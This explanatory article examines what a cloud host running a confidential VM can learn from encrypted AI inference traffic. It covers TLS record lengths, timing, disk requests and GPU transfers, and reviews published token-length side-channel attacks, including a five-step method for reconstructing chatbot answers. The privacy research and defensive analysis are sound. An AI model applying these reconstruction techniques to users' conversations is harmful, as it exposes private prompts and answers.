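# What the Host of a Confidential Virtual Machine Can Learn from Encrypted AI Inference Traffic

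## What a confidential VM hides from its host and what it leaves visible

Confidential computing is a group of processor features that let a customer run software on a rented computer while keeping the contents of its memory from the computer's owner. Cloud providers sell it mainly as confidential virtual machines, and AI companies run language models in them so that users can send prompts the cloud operator cannot read. The operator's machine still carries packets in and out and serves the disk that holds the model, so the operator can see the sizes, times, counts and addresses of all this traffic. Researchers have already inferred conversation topics and reconstructed parts of answers from encrypted AI traffic, as *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) recounts, though most of them observed the traffic from the network rather than from the host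 machine.

### Host, guest and confidential VM

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines at once. The operating system and programs inside one of them are the guest. The host is everything underneath: the physical machine, its kernel, the hypervisor that divides processor time and memory among the guests, and the software that emulates each guest's disk and network card. The host of an ordinary virtual machine can read the guest's memory at any time.

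A confidential VM prevents its host from reading the guest's memory and registers. The two versions in wide commercial use are AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, which *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis et al., 2024) compared on real hardware. In both, the processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host never holds, and it protects the guest's register contents whenever control returns to the hypervisor. Applications run unmodified. *RealmEye* (2026) points out that this design is attractive for AI because the operating system, deep-learning framework and model runtime all fit inside the VM without invasive changes.

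The guest chooses which pages (small, fixed-size blocks of memory) to encrypt, and a single bit in each page's address marks it as private or shared. The host and its devices can use only the shared pages, so all data the guest exchanges with them, including prompts and answers, must pass through those pages. AMD (2020) states in its white paper on SEV-SNP that the guest must protect this traffic itself, with HTTPS for the network and full disk encryption for storage.

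### Attestation

Memory encryption gives the customer little protection if the operator can secretly start a modified guest or pass off an ordinary virtual machine as a confidential one. Attestation lets the customer detect both. When the host loads the guest's initial code and data, a trusted component computes a running hash over them, called the measurement. This component is a separate small processor on AMD chips and a software module in a special processor mode on Intel chips. The guest can later request a report that contains the measurement and some data the guest chooses, with a signature that traces back to AMD or Intel. The customer supplies a random number with the request so that the operator cannot reuse an old report, then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

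If the guest puts its public encryption key in the report's free data field, a remote user knows that whatever they encrypt with that key can be opened only inside the guest that the report describes. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the company's commercial service, in which, before the user sends any data, an independent verifier confirms that the evidence is authentic and that the environment's key is bound to it.

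### Tokens, streaming and where the encryption ends

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of inference. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces one new token. In the second, decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. Most chat services stream the answer, sending each piece to the user as the model generates it.

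The usual protection on the way is TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. TLS cuts the data into records, encrypts each one, and puts a short header in front that gives the record's length in the clear. (How a length turns into information about a token is a matter of simple subtraction.)

Whether the operator can read a prompt depends on where TLS ends. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 white paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes two designs. In the first, the service provider decrypts the prompt at its own front end, where it can read it, and then passes it to the protected environment. In the second, the client encrypts the prompt so that only the protected environment can decrypt it. Only the second keeps the prompt from the operator. Google Cloud offers a software kit that implements it with a TLS session that is tied to attestation and ends in the inference server. In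 the prototype described in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), the user's laptop generates a new key pair for each session and agrees on a secret with the protected processor. Everything below assumes the second design, since otherwise the host could read the prompt without relying on metadata.

### The path of one chat request

Suppose a user sends a question to a model inside a confidential VM.

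1. The packets reach the host's network card. TLS hides the prompt. The network addresses, the port numbers, the packet sizes and the TLS record lengths are all readable, and the host needs the addresses to work out which guest the packets are for.

2. The host passes each packet to the guest through a virtual network card, typically virtio-net, a standard interface for this purpose. The guest has set aside empty buffers in shared memory. The host copies the packet into one of them, notes its length and signals the guest with an interrupt. It can read this buffer freely but finds only the ciphertext that came off the wire.

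3. The guest copies the packet from the shared buffer into private memory. Linux developers call the shared area a bounce buffer, and Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb* describes how confidential VMs force all device traffic through it. Past this point the host can no longer read the bytes, even as TLS ciphertext.

4. The TLS software in the guest decrypts the records. The prompt is now in plain text for the first time since it left the user's device, and only in private memory.

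5. The model processes the prompt. If it runs on the processor, the data stay where they are. If it runs on a GPU with a confidential mode, such as NVIDIA's H100, they have to cross one more exposed stretch. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *PipeLLM*, trace it: software in the guest encrypts the data with the AES-GCM cipher and places the ciphertext in shared memory, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. AES-GCM leaves the length of a message unchanged, so a host that watched the shared buffer could see how much data went across and when.

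6. The answer starts to come back. The server hands each new piece of text to the TLS software, which encrypts it into a record in private memory. The guest copies the finished packet into a bounce buffer and notifies the virtual network card. In a confidential VM even this notification takes an explicit call to the hypervisor, because the processor no longer lets the hypervisor inspect the guest to find out what it wants. The host then sends the packet on its way, with the same fields readable as in the first step.

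If the server sends each token separately, a 300-token answer gives the host 300 record lengths and 300 timestamps, in order. The host often gets less detail than this, because many servers group tokens and a guest under load may notify the host of several packets with one call.

### The path of one disk read

Disk traffic follows a similar route, except that the guest must give the host the location of the data on the disk. When a program in the guest needs part of a file, such as some of the model's weights, the guest's kernel first checks its page cache, which holds copies of recently used file data in private memory. If the data is there, the host sees no disk request.

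If the piece is not there, the guest's file system works out which numbered blocks hold it. The guest then sends a request through virtio-blk, the disk counterpart of virtio-net, giving the starting position on the disk, the amount of data and the memory address where the data should go. The request is unencrypted because the host must read it to know what to fetch. The memory address reveals little by itself because, as Jo and colleagues note, it points to a bounce buffer in shared memory and not to the data's final location. The host fills the buffer, and the guest copies the contents into private memory, usually into the page cache.

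Whether the host can read the data on the guest's disk depends on the guest's setup. With dm-crypt, the usual disk encryption on Linux, the host stores and returns ciphertext, which the guest decrypts after copying it into private memory. The encryption doesn't move blocks, so the host sees the same block number each time the guest requests the same block. Another common tool, dm-verity, checks read-only data against a tree of hashes so that the guest can detect tampering, but it doesn't hide the data. An operator serving a publicly available model might reasonably use dm-verity alone. The host could then look up which file, and which part of the model, each request was for.

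Linux also makes the host's record of disk activity more detailed, because it limits each bounce buffer, and thus each disk request, to 256 KiB. Reading one gibibyte of weights therefore takes at least 4,096 requests, and the host sees the position and time of each. It learns the same things about writes.

This copying is slow, and Misono and colleagues measured a performance loss of up to 60% in a demanding network benchmark. Hardware makers are working on a standard, TDISP, that would let a device write directly into private memory once the guest has verified it, but the processors in that comparison did not support it. TDISP would do little to hide network traffic from the host, because the packets would still travel over wires and switches that the operator runs. It might hide more about disk use, because a guest that communicated with a trusted drive over an encrypted link would no longer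 have to give its block numbers to the host's software.

### What the host can and cannot observe

The table assumes TLS that ends inside the guest and a disk under dm-crypt.

| | Open to the host | Hidden from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Network addresses and ports at both ends, number of connections, when each opens and closes | Account names, passwords and anything else sent inside TLS |
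| Prompt | Record lengths, direction, time of arrival | Text, attached files, model settings |
| Streamed answer | Length and time of each record, number of records | The tokens and the text they form |
| Disk | Block numbers, amount of data, read or write, time | File contents, file names, which program asked |
| GPU transfers | Size and time of ciphertext in shared memory | Prompts, weights and intermediate results |
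| Guest memory | Which pages are shared, how much memory the guest uses | Contents of private pages and registers |

The address in the first row need not be the user's. If the user connects through an intermediary, the host sees the intermediary's address.

Attestation does not stop the host from observing packets and block numbers. An attestation report describes the software that the host loaded into the guest. Misono and colleagues stress that the launch measurement covers only the guest's initial state, though further mechanisms can add components that load later in the boot. The measurement does not cover the host's own software, so an operator can log every packet and block number without changing it. Measuring the hypervisor as well would help little, because even an unmodified hypervisor needs these values to do its job, and the operator could record the packets at the next switch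 instead. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, likewise assumes that the host keeps full control of data in transit between the guest and the devices that the host manages. A report can, however, show a user that the guest runs a program that disguises its traffic, for instance by padding its messages, provided the hardware's measurement includes that program.

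### Traffic metadata and memory-access side channels

Leaks through traffic metadata are easy to confuse with leaks through memory access, a better-known weakness of confidential VMs. A side channel is any unintended route by which observable behaviour reveals protected data, and much of the research on confidential VMs concerns side channels in memory access. In these attacks, the host tries to find out which parts of private memory the guest accesses, and when. If a program looks up a different address for each token, the pattern of addresses can reveal the tokens. *SparSEEty* and *TDXRay* both describe recovering prompts from Intel TDX guests in this way.

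The host must actively intervene to observe such patterns. To track page accesses on Intel TDX, it must block a range of the guest's memory, force the guest's processor cores to drop their stored address translations, and wait for the guest's next access to cause a page fault, an interruption that hands control to the host. To observe patterns through the processor's cache, it must repeatedly probe the cache and time the results. These interventions slow the guest down and carry some risk of detection. Traffic metadata requires no such intervention, because the host receives it with every packet and disk request and can collect all of it by keeping logs.

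When a TDX guest first accesses memory that it has not yet been given, the host has to supply a page. The host therefore learns the order and timing of these requests without having to induce them. Jo and colleagues group page faults, page allocation and disk requests together as side channels, and their attack combines all three.

Memory-access patterns and record lengths need different remedies. The manufacturers largely leave it to the guest's developers to hide memory-access patterns. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026), a bulletin on a toolkit of that name for tracing SEV-SNP guests, places the techniques outside the SEV-SNP threat model and recommends algorithms whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) likewise refers developers to the company's guidance on side channels. A guest could follow all of this advice and still reveal the length of a word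 through the length of the record it sends.

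## Whether the host sees more than a network eavesdropper

Researchers have run almost all published traffic attacks on language models from the network. *Whisper Leak* (2025), for example, infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, and *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* assumes the attacker is a local eavesdropper or an internet provider. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a packet-size or timing attack run from the host of a confidential VM. The two host-side attacks mentioned earlier, SparSEEty and TDXRay, both relied on memory accesses, and SparSEEty also relied on disk requests. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists side-channel leakage during token-by-token generation as an open problem.

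That the network attacks would also work for the host is therefore an inference. It rests on four premises:

1. The host handles every packet that enters or leaves the guest, so it has every size an eavesdropper has.
2. It can record the time of each packet before the network adds any delay.
3. It can tell the users' connections apart.
4. It can collect labelled examples (traffic recorded for prompts it already knows) by querying the same service.

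If all four hold, an attack that works from the network should work at least as well from the host. How far they hold depends on the deployment.

### Packets and records

When the user's TLS connection terminates inside the guest, the host can almost certainly see the same record sizes as an eavesdropper near the user. Every record of the answer passes through the host's machine before it reaches the eavesdropper, and its length doesn't change on the way.

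The host's software may not see individual packets, though. Guests often save work through segmentation offload, handing over a buffer of up to about 64 KB for the network card to cut into packets. A similar mechanism joins incoming packets together. Buffering data this way does little to hide record lengths, because each TLS record in the buffer still starts with a readable header that gives its length. The host does lose timing detail, since all the records in a buffer share one timestamp, but the loss is small if the guest sends each token as soon as it is ready. Some clouds connect the guest directly to the network card, bypassing the host's software. The operator would then have to record traffic in the card or at the next switch.

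A front end between the user and the guest can change what a network eavesdropper sees. *NetEcho* (2025), an attack on streamed answers, notes that eavesdroppers get different traces depending on how a service arranges its front end and back end, and that a packet holding several tokens reveals only their total length. Even a front end that cannot decrypt the answer can pack several encrypted pieces into one record. The host therefore gets a finer trace than the eavesdropper if the guest sends single tokens and the front end groups them, but not if the guest does the grouping.

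### Telling users apart

Many published results depend on cleanly separating one interaction from the next. The benchmark's researchers assume that the attacker can correctly mark where each interaction starts and ends, and they split their own traces using logged start and end times. A host can do nearly as well if each user has a separate connection to the guest. A load balancer that only forwards connections keeps them separate.

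A gateway that terminates the outer TLS connection can forward many users' encrypted requests over a single HTTP/2 connection, a practice known as multiplexing. HTTP/2 gives each request a stream number, but TLS encrypts that number, so the host sees one interleaved series of records and cannot tell directly which user each belongs to. Multiplexing hides little when only one answer is in progress, but on a busy server it could prevent an attack that needs the complete sequence of one answer's record lengths.

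A cloud operator that runs both the gateway and the host can log the separate connections at the gateway and match them to the traffic at the host. If an independent party runs the gateway, the cloud operator doesn't have those logs. An Oblivious HTTP relay is designed to create this separation. Load balancing can also spread a user's successive requests across several machines. Each host would then see traffic from only part of a conversation, but an operator with logs from all of them could piece that traffic together.

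### Timing on a busy server

Recording packets at the host removes network delay but not the delays inside the server, which can be much larger. Inference servers process several users' requests together in a batch, so the timing of one answer depends on the other requests in the batch.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured how load affects the time to the first token. With 32 requests in progress on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the median was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode, because the confidential server had reached its capacity. At 40 and 50 requests, with both servers near their limits, the gap was only 9.7%. An attacker who used this delay to estimate a prompt's length would mostly be measuring how long the request waited in the queue.

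Some servers deliberately delay requests. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues tested one scheduling rule that holds requests until enough have arrived to fill the most efficient batch (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025). Under that rule, the time at which a user's answer begins depends partly on when other users send their requests.

Unlike an eavesdropper near one user, the host sees the traffic of everyone on the machine, so it can estimate how many requests are in progress and partly correct for the load. How much accuracy this would recover is unknown.

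The benchmark gives some indication of how much an attacker can infer from timing when there is little network delay. It assumes an attacker on the network, but the researchers ran the models and the packet capture on the same server, so their traces should contain very little of that delay. They identified which of ten models was answering with 97.7% accuracy when the prompt was fixed, and which of six categories a prompt belonged to with 76.7% accuracy when the model was fixed. The second figure is the relevant one for a host that already knows the model. It is well above the 17% that guessing would give, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work on a confidential VM with many users.

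### Labelled examples

Classifiers need training data. If the service is open to the public, the operator can collect this data by creating an account, sending its own prompts and recording the resulting traffic at the host. A hospital or law firm with a private deployment would refuse those queries.

The operator might then build a copy of the guest. A provider that wants its users to check attestation reports has to give them the expected measurement, and it may also publish the software. If the model is public too, the operator can start an identical guest on identical hardware and query it. The operator cannot do this if the weights are private or the system prompt is hidden, and a classifier trained on examples from a merely similar setup may be inaccurate. In the fixed-rate tests by Wang and colleagues, confidential mode alone raised the average time to first token by 21.8% for one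 model and 27.8% for the other, so a classifier trained on traffic from an ordinary GPU would probably need retraining.

Even with a perfect copy of the service, the operator would still have to guess what people ask. The benchmark used 60 prompts, and every trace belonged to a closed list of categories, but real users may ask about things outside such a list. Attacks that work directly from record lengths depend less on examples from the same service, so refusing to answer the host's queries is a weaker defence against them.

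### Control over processors and packets

The host also schedules the guest's virtual processors and can see when each one goes idle and wakes. On a server without a GPU, the processors do the model's calculations, so their busy periods should roughly match when the prompt is processed and the answer is generated. On a GPU server, the busy periods mostly show when the guest is preparing work for the GPU. Packet times already reveal much of this, but processor activity could help when a gateway or a batching rule has obscured those times.

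The host's power to interfere may be more useful to it. It can hold, drop or reorder packets, or pause the guest entirely. TLS lets the user and the guest detect altered or missing data, but it accepts data that arrive late. Confidential computing does not guarantee availability either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, places denial of service outside the threat model.

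A host could remove the noise from other users by holding back their requests for a few seconds while the target's prompt runs alone. To the other users, this would look like a busy server. An eavesdropper who controls a router could also delay packets, but only those that pass through that router. No published experiment appears to have tried isolating a prompt this way on a confidential VM, and it would not work well where a gateway has merged the connections, since the host would not know which requests to hold.

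### Encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU

A confidential GPU and the guest exchange ciphertext through shared buffers, which creates another source of metadata that never reaches the network. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that on the H100 this ciphertext covers commands, data and kernels (small GPU programs). Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that these buffers belong to NVIDIA's driver and are separate from the Linux bounce buffers that carry network and disk traffic.

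Tan and colleagues describe how the encryption prevents replay. The guest and the GPU agree on a starting number, use it in the first encryption and raise it by one for each later transfer. The same data therefore produces different ciphertext every time. The host cannot recognise a repeated prompt by comparing bytes and can observe only the size, timing and number of transfers.

Collecting even those takes more effort than logging packets. The GPU fetches the ciphertext itself, so the host's software receives no request to log. The host would have to keep checking the shared memory for changes or monitor the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU.

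Here is what it might learn at each stage, if it could measure the transfers exactly:

- **Loading a model.** The weights cross once and then stay on the GPU. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues switched between models of 16.07, 17.07 and 26.98 GB, which a host could tell apart by volume alone.
- **Reading the prompt.** The guest sends the prompt to the GPU as a list of token numbers. Each number normally takes the same amount of space, so the size of the list would give the prompt's length in tokens.
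- **Each decoding step.** The guest submits kernels, and the GPU returns the number of the token it has chosen for each request in the batch. The size of this reply could show how many requests are in the batch. It would not show the length of the word, because the numbers for a short token and a long one take up equal space.
- **Moving a conversation off the GPU.** When GPU memory runs short, some servers move a conversation's attention cache, the intermediate results the model keeps for every token so far, to the guest's memory. The size of the cache grows with the length of the conversation.

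The decoding step matters most for user privacy. If the host could time each reply from the GPU, it would know when every token was generated, even if the server held tokens back and sent ten to the user in one record. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, with eight requests in a batch, a step took 6.79 milliseconds, so the host would have to check the shared memory at least that often. Each step also involved about 185 submissions to the GPU. That count depends mainly on the server's software, and recording the whole step as one replayable command (a full CUDA graph) reduces it to a few.

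The cache transfers are larger and should be easier to spot. Tan and colleagues found that swaps of weights or cache usually exceed 128 KB, while other transfers are usually under 8 KB, and that their sizes, which can be calculated in advance, distinguish weights from cache. Their software uses this inside the guest to predict what the GPU will need next. A host with the same sizes could apply the same rule. For a standard transformer, the cache takes

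2 × layers × vector width × bytes per number

for each token. OPT-30B, one of the models they served, has 48 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, which at two bytes per number comes to about 1.4 MB per token. A swap of 690 MB would then suggest a conversation of roughly 500 tokens. Servers move the cache in blocks of several tokens, so the estimate would be slightly rough.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their own system leaks a little more. When it predicts wrongly, it sends one-byte dummy transfers to resynchronize the encryption counter. An attacker who notices these transfers can tell that the server is swapping and how often its predictions fail. Tan and colleagues call the security implications unclear.

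It is also unclear whether a host can measure the transfers that carry tokens. Gu and colleagues come closest to answering this. They dumped shared memory from the hypervisor and found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of messages between the driver and the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the headers readable. The host can find these messages by scanning memory, because the table that lists their locations begins with its own address. The headers show how many messages are waiting and, in some cases, their type.

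The same team timed 4,394 memory transfers to and from the control processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference within the smaller range. These timings are too coarse for counting the requests in a batch, because at four bytes per token ID, the reply for a batch of 64 is only 256 bytes.

Those transfers also took a different path from the prompts and tokens. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, handles user data in closed-source code, and Gu and colleagues rate the security of that path as unknown. Published accounts also disagree about how kernels reach the GPU. Asad and Grunseid attribute the overhead of each submission to the control processor's message channel, which would let the host read a header each time. Gu and colleagues found that CUDA manages kernel launches in a way that is not visible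 to the kernel driver, and they suspect that a different security processor is involved.

No published attack appears to recover prompts or answers from the sizes and times of these encrypted transfers. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed neural networks by spying on memory and PCIe traffic, but it predates encryption on these links and targeted the model rather than its users. *PAGE404* (2026) comes closer by distinguishing prompt processing from token generation and estimating prompt length, in a test of 20 prompts run one at a time on the small model Gemma 3 1B. However, it measures delays in moving pages of GPU memory rather than traffic through a confidential VM's shared buffers.

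If GPUs adopt TDISP, the planned standard for direct access to private memory, the host's software will no longer have a shared buffer to watch. Someone with a probe on the encrypted link might still see how much data crossed it and when. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for the link encryption in February 2026, but that NVIDIA's driver at the time still used shared buffers on both Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor, Blackwell.

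## How the size of an encrypted record reveals the length of a token

TLS adds a fixed number of bytes to the data it encrypts, so anyone who can see a record's length can subtract that number to get the length of the data. If a server sends each token in its own record, the observer can calculate the number of characters in every token of the answer.

### From record length to token length

The current version of the standard is the IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, from July 2026. The last two bytes of each record's five-byte header give the length of the encrypted part. That length is

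content + 1 byte for the content type + authentication tag + padding

The tag lets the receiver detect tampering. With AES-GCM, the default cipher, it is 16 bytes long. Padding is optional, and without it the visible length is the content plus 17 bytes. Some ciphers in older versions of TLS rounded the data up to a multiple of 16 bytes, which obscured small differences in size, but AES-GCM doesn't round.

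Servers usually wrap each token in a short piece of JSON, a text format for structured data. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, a 2024 post by a network company that also hosts language models, gives examples of the events its own service streams. Without the padding that Cloudflare later added, the event for the token " rash" would be

`data: {"response":" rash"}`

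followed by two line breaks. Everything apart from the token takes up 23 bytes, and it is the same 23 bytes each time. TLS adds its 17, so the record is always 40 bytes longer than the token.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues discovered this leak. *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), their paper on it, uses the example "I need more details about your rash." The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits this sentence into eight tokens and attaches each space to the word after it.

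| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON event (bytes) | 24 | 28 | 28 | 31 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| Record length (bytes) | 41 | 45 | 45 | 48 | 46 | 45 | 45 | 41 |
| Record length minus 40 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The observer sees only the record lengths. Subtracting 40 from each gives the bottom row, which is the token-length sequence.

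To do this, the observer has to know the number 40. It can measure the number by sending its own queries, or it can find the shortest record in the answer, which probably holds a single punctuation mark, and subtract one from its length. HTTP framing and packet headers add bytes that the example leaves out, but as long as they stay the same size, they only change the number to subtract. In Cloudflare's capture, the packet for "Port" was 95 bytes and the next, for "ug", was 93, so the number to subtract was 91.

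The subtraction gives the token's length in bytes rather than characters. JSON writes a line break or a quotation mark inside the text as two bytes, and an accented letter takes two or more. A field that changes length, such as an event counter going from 9 to 10, shifts the result by one byte at a predictable place. None of this makes token lengths much harder to infer for English text.

### Cumulative messages, grouped tokens and compression

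Not every server sends one token per record. The same sentence produces quite different record lengths depending on how the server packs it.

| How the server sends the sentence | Record lengths | What an observer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| One token per record | 41, 45, 45, 48, 46, 45, 45, 41 | All eight token lengths |
| All the text so far in every record | 41, 46, 51, 59, 65, 70, 75, 76 | All eight token lengths |
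| Two tokens joined in one event | 46, 53, 51, 46 | Combined lengths of 6, 13, 11 and 6 |
| Two separate events in one record | 69, 76, 74, 69 | The same combined lengths, with two tokens in each |
| The whole sentence in one event | 76 | Total length of 36 |

Cumulative messages, which repeat all the text so far, do not hide token lengths. The observer subtracts each record's length from the next one's to get the length of the new token. The constant overhead cancels out, so it matters only for the first token. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot both sent cumulative messages when Weiss and colleagues examined them.

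An observer must combine packet sizes to find the length of a long cumulative message. ChatGPT's website used QUIC, a newer protocol that encrypts whole packets instead of TLS records, and each packet was limited to 1,200 bytes, including a 28-byte header. A 2,000-byte message therefore travelled as one packet of 1,200 bytes and another of 856. The observer adds these sizes and subtracts the two headers to get 2,000.

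Grouping tokens destroys information. A combined length of 13 could be one long token, or two tokens split in any of twelve ways, such as 5 and 8 or 6 and 7. But if the server packs several complete events into one record, the repeated envelope reveals the number of tokens. *NetEcho* describes an 804-byte packet from DeepSeek's API that held three 264-byte envelopes, which leaves 12 characters for the three tokens together.

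Compression makes the subtraction unreliable. A compressor replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier appearance. If the server compresses the stream event by event, the envelope shrinks to a few bytes after its first appearance. A new word still takes close to a byte per letter, but a repeated word takes perhaps two or three bytes, whatever its length. The record sizes still depend on the text, and they now give some indication of which words repeat. Weiss and colleagues warn that compression may not remove the leak completely, and cite earlier research on search engines' autocomplete traffic. Compression has also caused leaks. In the CRIME attack of 2012, attackers added guesses to a user's encrypted web traffic and watched whether the result got shorter.

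Some services encrypt the answer a second time inside TLS, so that only the user's device can open it. The second layer adds another constant to the record's length and has little other effect on it. If the service then encodes the ciphertext as base64, small differences in token length may be hidden, because base64 turns each group of up to three bytes into four characters. With a 16-byte tag on each token, tokens of 3, 4 and 5 bytes would all have one encoded length, and tokens of 6, 7 and 8 bytes would all have another.

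### How many sentences fit the same lengths

Token lengths alone leave a very large number of possible sentences. Suppose a tokenizer has 100,000 tokens spread evenly over ten lengths. Each length then leaves 10,000 possible tokens, and an eight-token sentence leaves 10³² combinations. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but many are not. Weiss and colleagues give the example of "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second. They count at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so about 796,000 grammatical sentences fit.

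Context rules out many of the tokens that fit a given length. In "I need more details about your ___", a five-character token (a space and four letters) could be "rash", "skin", "trip" or "plan". If the previous sentence was about an itch, "trip" and "plan" are unlikely. Some sequences of lengths are distinctive even without context. "Yellowstone National Park" gives 12, 9 and 5 if each word is one token, and few other common phrases share that pattern. Weiss and colleagues found that their attack often recovered this name exactly, whatever the surrounding text.

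In ordinary English, even the shortest word, "a", comes with a leading space and so has a length of 2. A token of length 1 is therefore almost certainly a punctuation mark. (The "I" at the start of the example is an exception because no space comes before it.) This lets the observer see roughly where clauses and sentences end. The observer can also recognize lists, because a colon with two line breaks, followed by "1" and a full stop, has the lengths 3, 1 and 1.

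The lengths also depend on the tokenizer. *NetEcho* found that DeepSeek's tokenizer splits "severability" into pieces of 5 and 7 letters, while GPT's splits it into pieces of 2, 3 and 7. Large vendors publish their tokenizers, so an attacker who knows the model can account for how its tokenizer splits words.

Even perfect use of context leaves some ambiguity. In the diagram that introduces their attack, Weiss and colleagues show a reconstruction with "some details" in place of "more details" and "feel like" in place of "look like". Each wrong word has as many letters as the right one, so an observer could not use the record lengths to tell them apart.

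### The attack of Weiss and colleagues

Weiss and colleagues, a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, looked at the traffic of 15 AI services in early 2024. They marked ten as vulnerable:

- OpenAI's ChatGPT, its marketplace of customised GPTs and its API
- Microsoft Copilot
- Anthropic's Claude
- Writesonic's Chatsonic
- the assistants of Notion, ClickUp, TextCortex and CKSource

Weiss and colleagues listed Quora's Poe, Perplexity and CopyAI as possibly vulnerable. In their March 2024 preprint, they also counted Cloudflare's Workers AI among the vulnerable services.

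Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot were the only two services they did not mark as exposed. Their table gives no method for extracting token lengths from either, possibly because neither service streamed its responses token by token.

The attacker in their study is a network eavesdropper, and the attack has five steps:

1. Pick out the service's traffic by the server's address and the protocol.
2. Find where the answer starts and ends. ChatGPT sent a fixed preamble of 4,200 bytes at the start, and the message size jumped by 71 bytes at the end.
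3. Subtract to get the token-length sequence.
4. Cut the sequence at every token of length 1, and merge any piece shorter than ten tokens with the one after it. The resulting segments are roughly sentences.
5. Have a language model turn each segment of lengths into text.

A host could skip the first step, since it already knows which guest it is watching.

#### Two models that translate lengths into text

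Weiss and colleagues treated the last step as a problem of translating token lengths into text. They started from T5, an open model that Google had trained for tasks such as translation, and added a new symbol to its vocabulary for each possible length. They then trained two copies. The first took only the lengths of the opening segment as input and generated a guess at its text. The second handled every later segment, and its input also included the text guessed for the previous segment. They ran each model several times per segment and kept the guess with the highest confidence score.

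There are two models because AI assistants tend to open their answers with a few standard phrases, such as "Sure, I can provide information on", and then change style. A model trained only on openings can learn those phrases better.

The training data came from UltraChat, a public collection of 1.5 million conversations generated with GPT-4 Turbo. Weiss and colleagues used only the first answer from each of the 570,000 conversations on general questions, setting aside 10,000 answers for validation and 10,000 for testing. Answers averaged about 12.6 sentences of 17.5 tokens each. Training on NVIDIA RTX 6000 hardware took about two days for the first model and ten days for the second, so a small group could easily carry out the attack.

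This resembles a known-plaintext attack, in which the attacker already has samples of the text that the target encrypts. Here the samples are answers from the same assistant.

#### What counted as success

A paraphrase can reveal as much as the exact text, so an exact match is too strict a test for a privacy attack. Weiss and colleagues instead used a separate model to convert the original and the reconstruction into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then computed the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated sentences.

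They counted a reconstruction as a success if it scored above 0.5. They chose that threshold by showing 50 pairs of sentences to 100 people recruited online and asking whether the reconstruction revealed the content or topic of the original. Most participants said yes when the score was above roughly 0.5.

The threshold is fairly generous. One reconstruction that passed, with a score of 0.66, described alcohol as harming "sleep patterns" where the original had "liver function". The wrong words have the same lengths as the right ones. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about alcohol and health, but would get the health problem wrong. Another reconstruction passed at 0.53 with "weight loss and inflammation" in place of "mental focus and productivity", which preserves little beyond the fact that the answer was about food.

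Weiss and colleagues also used a stricter threshold of 0.9 to identify reconstructions close to the original wording. One reconstruction that scored 0.92, of a sentence about legal considerations in a divorce, had "potential" instead of "important" and "someone" instead of "couples", but was otherwise correct.

#### Results

| Test on 10,000 GPT-4 answers | First segment | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
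| Topic recovered (similarity above 0.5) | 52.78% | 38.00% |
| Close to the original wording (above 0.9) | 27.05% | 8.83% |
| Identical, character for character | 12.85% | 1.05% |

The more widely quoted figures, 29% of responses reconstructed and the topic inferred for 55%, come from the preprint. The final paper replaced them with 27% and 53%. The detailed results show that all of these are shares of first segments, although both abstracts present them as shares of the assistant's responses. Reconstructions of whole answers came close to the original wording in 8.8% of cases in the final paper and 5.5% in the preprint. The first segment is often enough to expose the topic, so the headline figures are a reasonable measure of that risk, but they greatly overstate how much text an eavesdropper could have read.

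First segments are easier to recover than whole answers, largely because they often contain stock phrases. Openings such as "As an AI language model, I don't have personal" recur so often that an attacker only needs the token lengths to pick out the right one. Later segments depend more on the particular question. Errors also carry over, because the second model relies on earlier text that may already be wrong. Weiss and colleagues found that when the first segment scored above 0.6, the attack on the whole answer generally succeeded too.

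In one of their longer examples of a good reconstruction, the original text was a numbered list of six ways to develop self-compassion. The attack recovered all six headings correctly, along with most of the opening sentence, but made up parts of the advice under them and numbered the first four items 1, 4, 4 and 3. Numbering errors are expected because every digit has the same length. For the same reason, the attack couldn't reliably distinguish a dose of 20 mg from one of 50 mg. The six correct headings also suggest that the model had seen very similar lists in training. For the final paper, Weiss and colleagues removed test prompts that contained all the words of a training prompt or shared its first eight words, but prompts that asked for the same advice in different words could remain.

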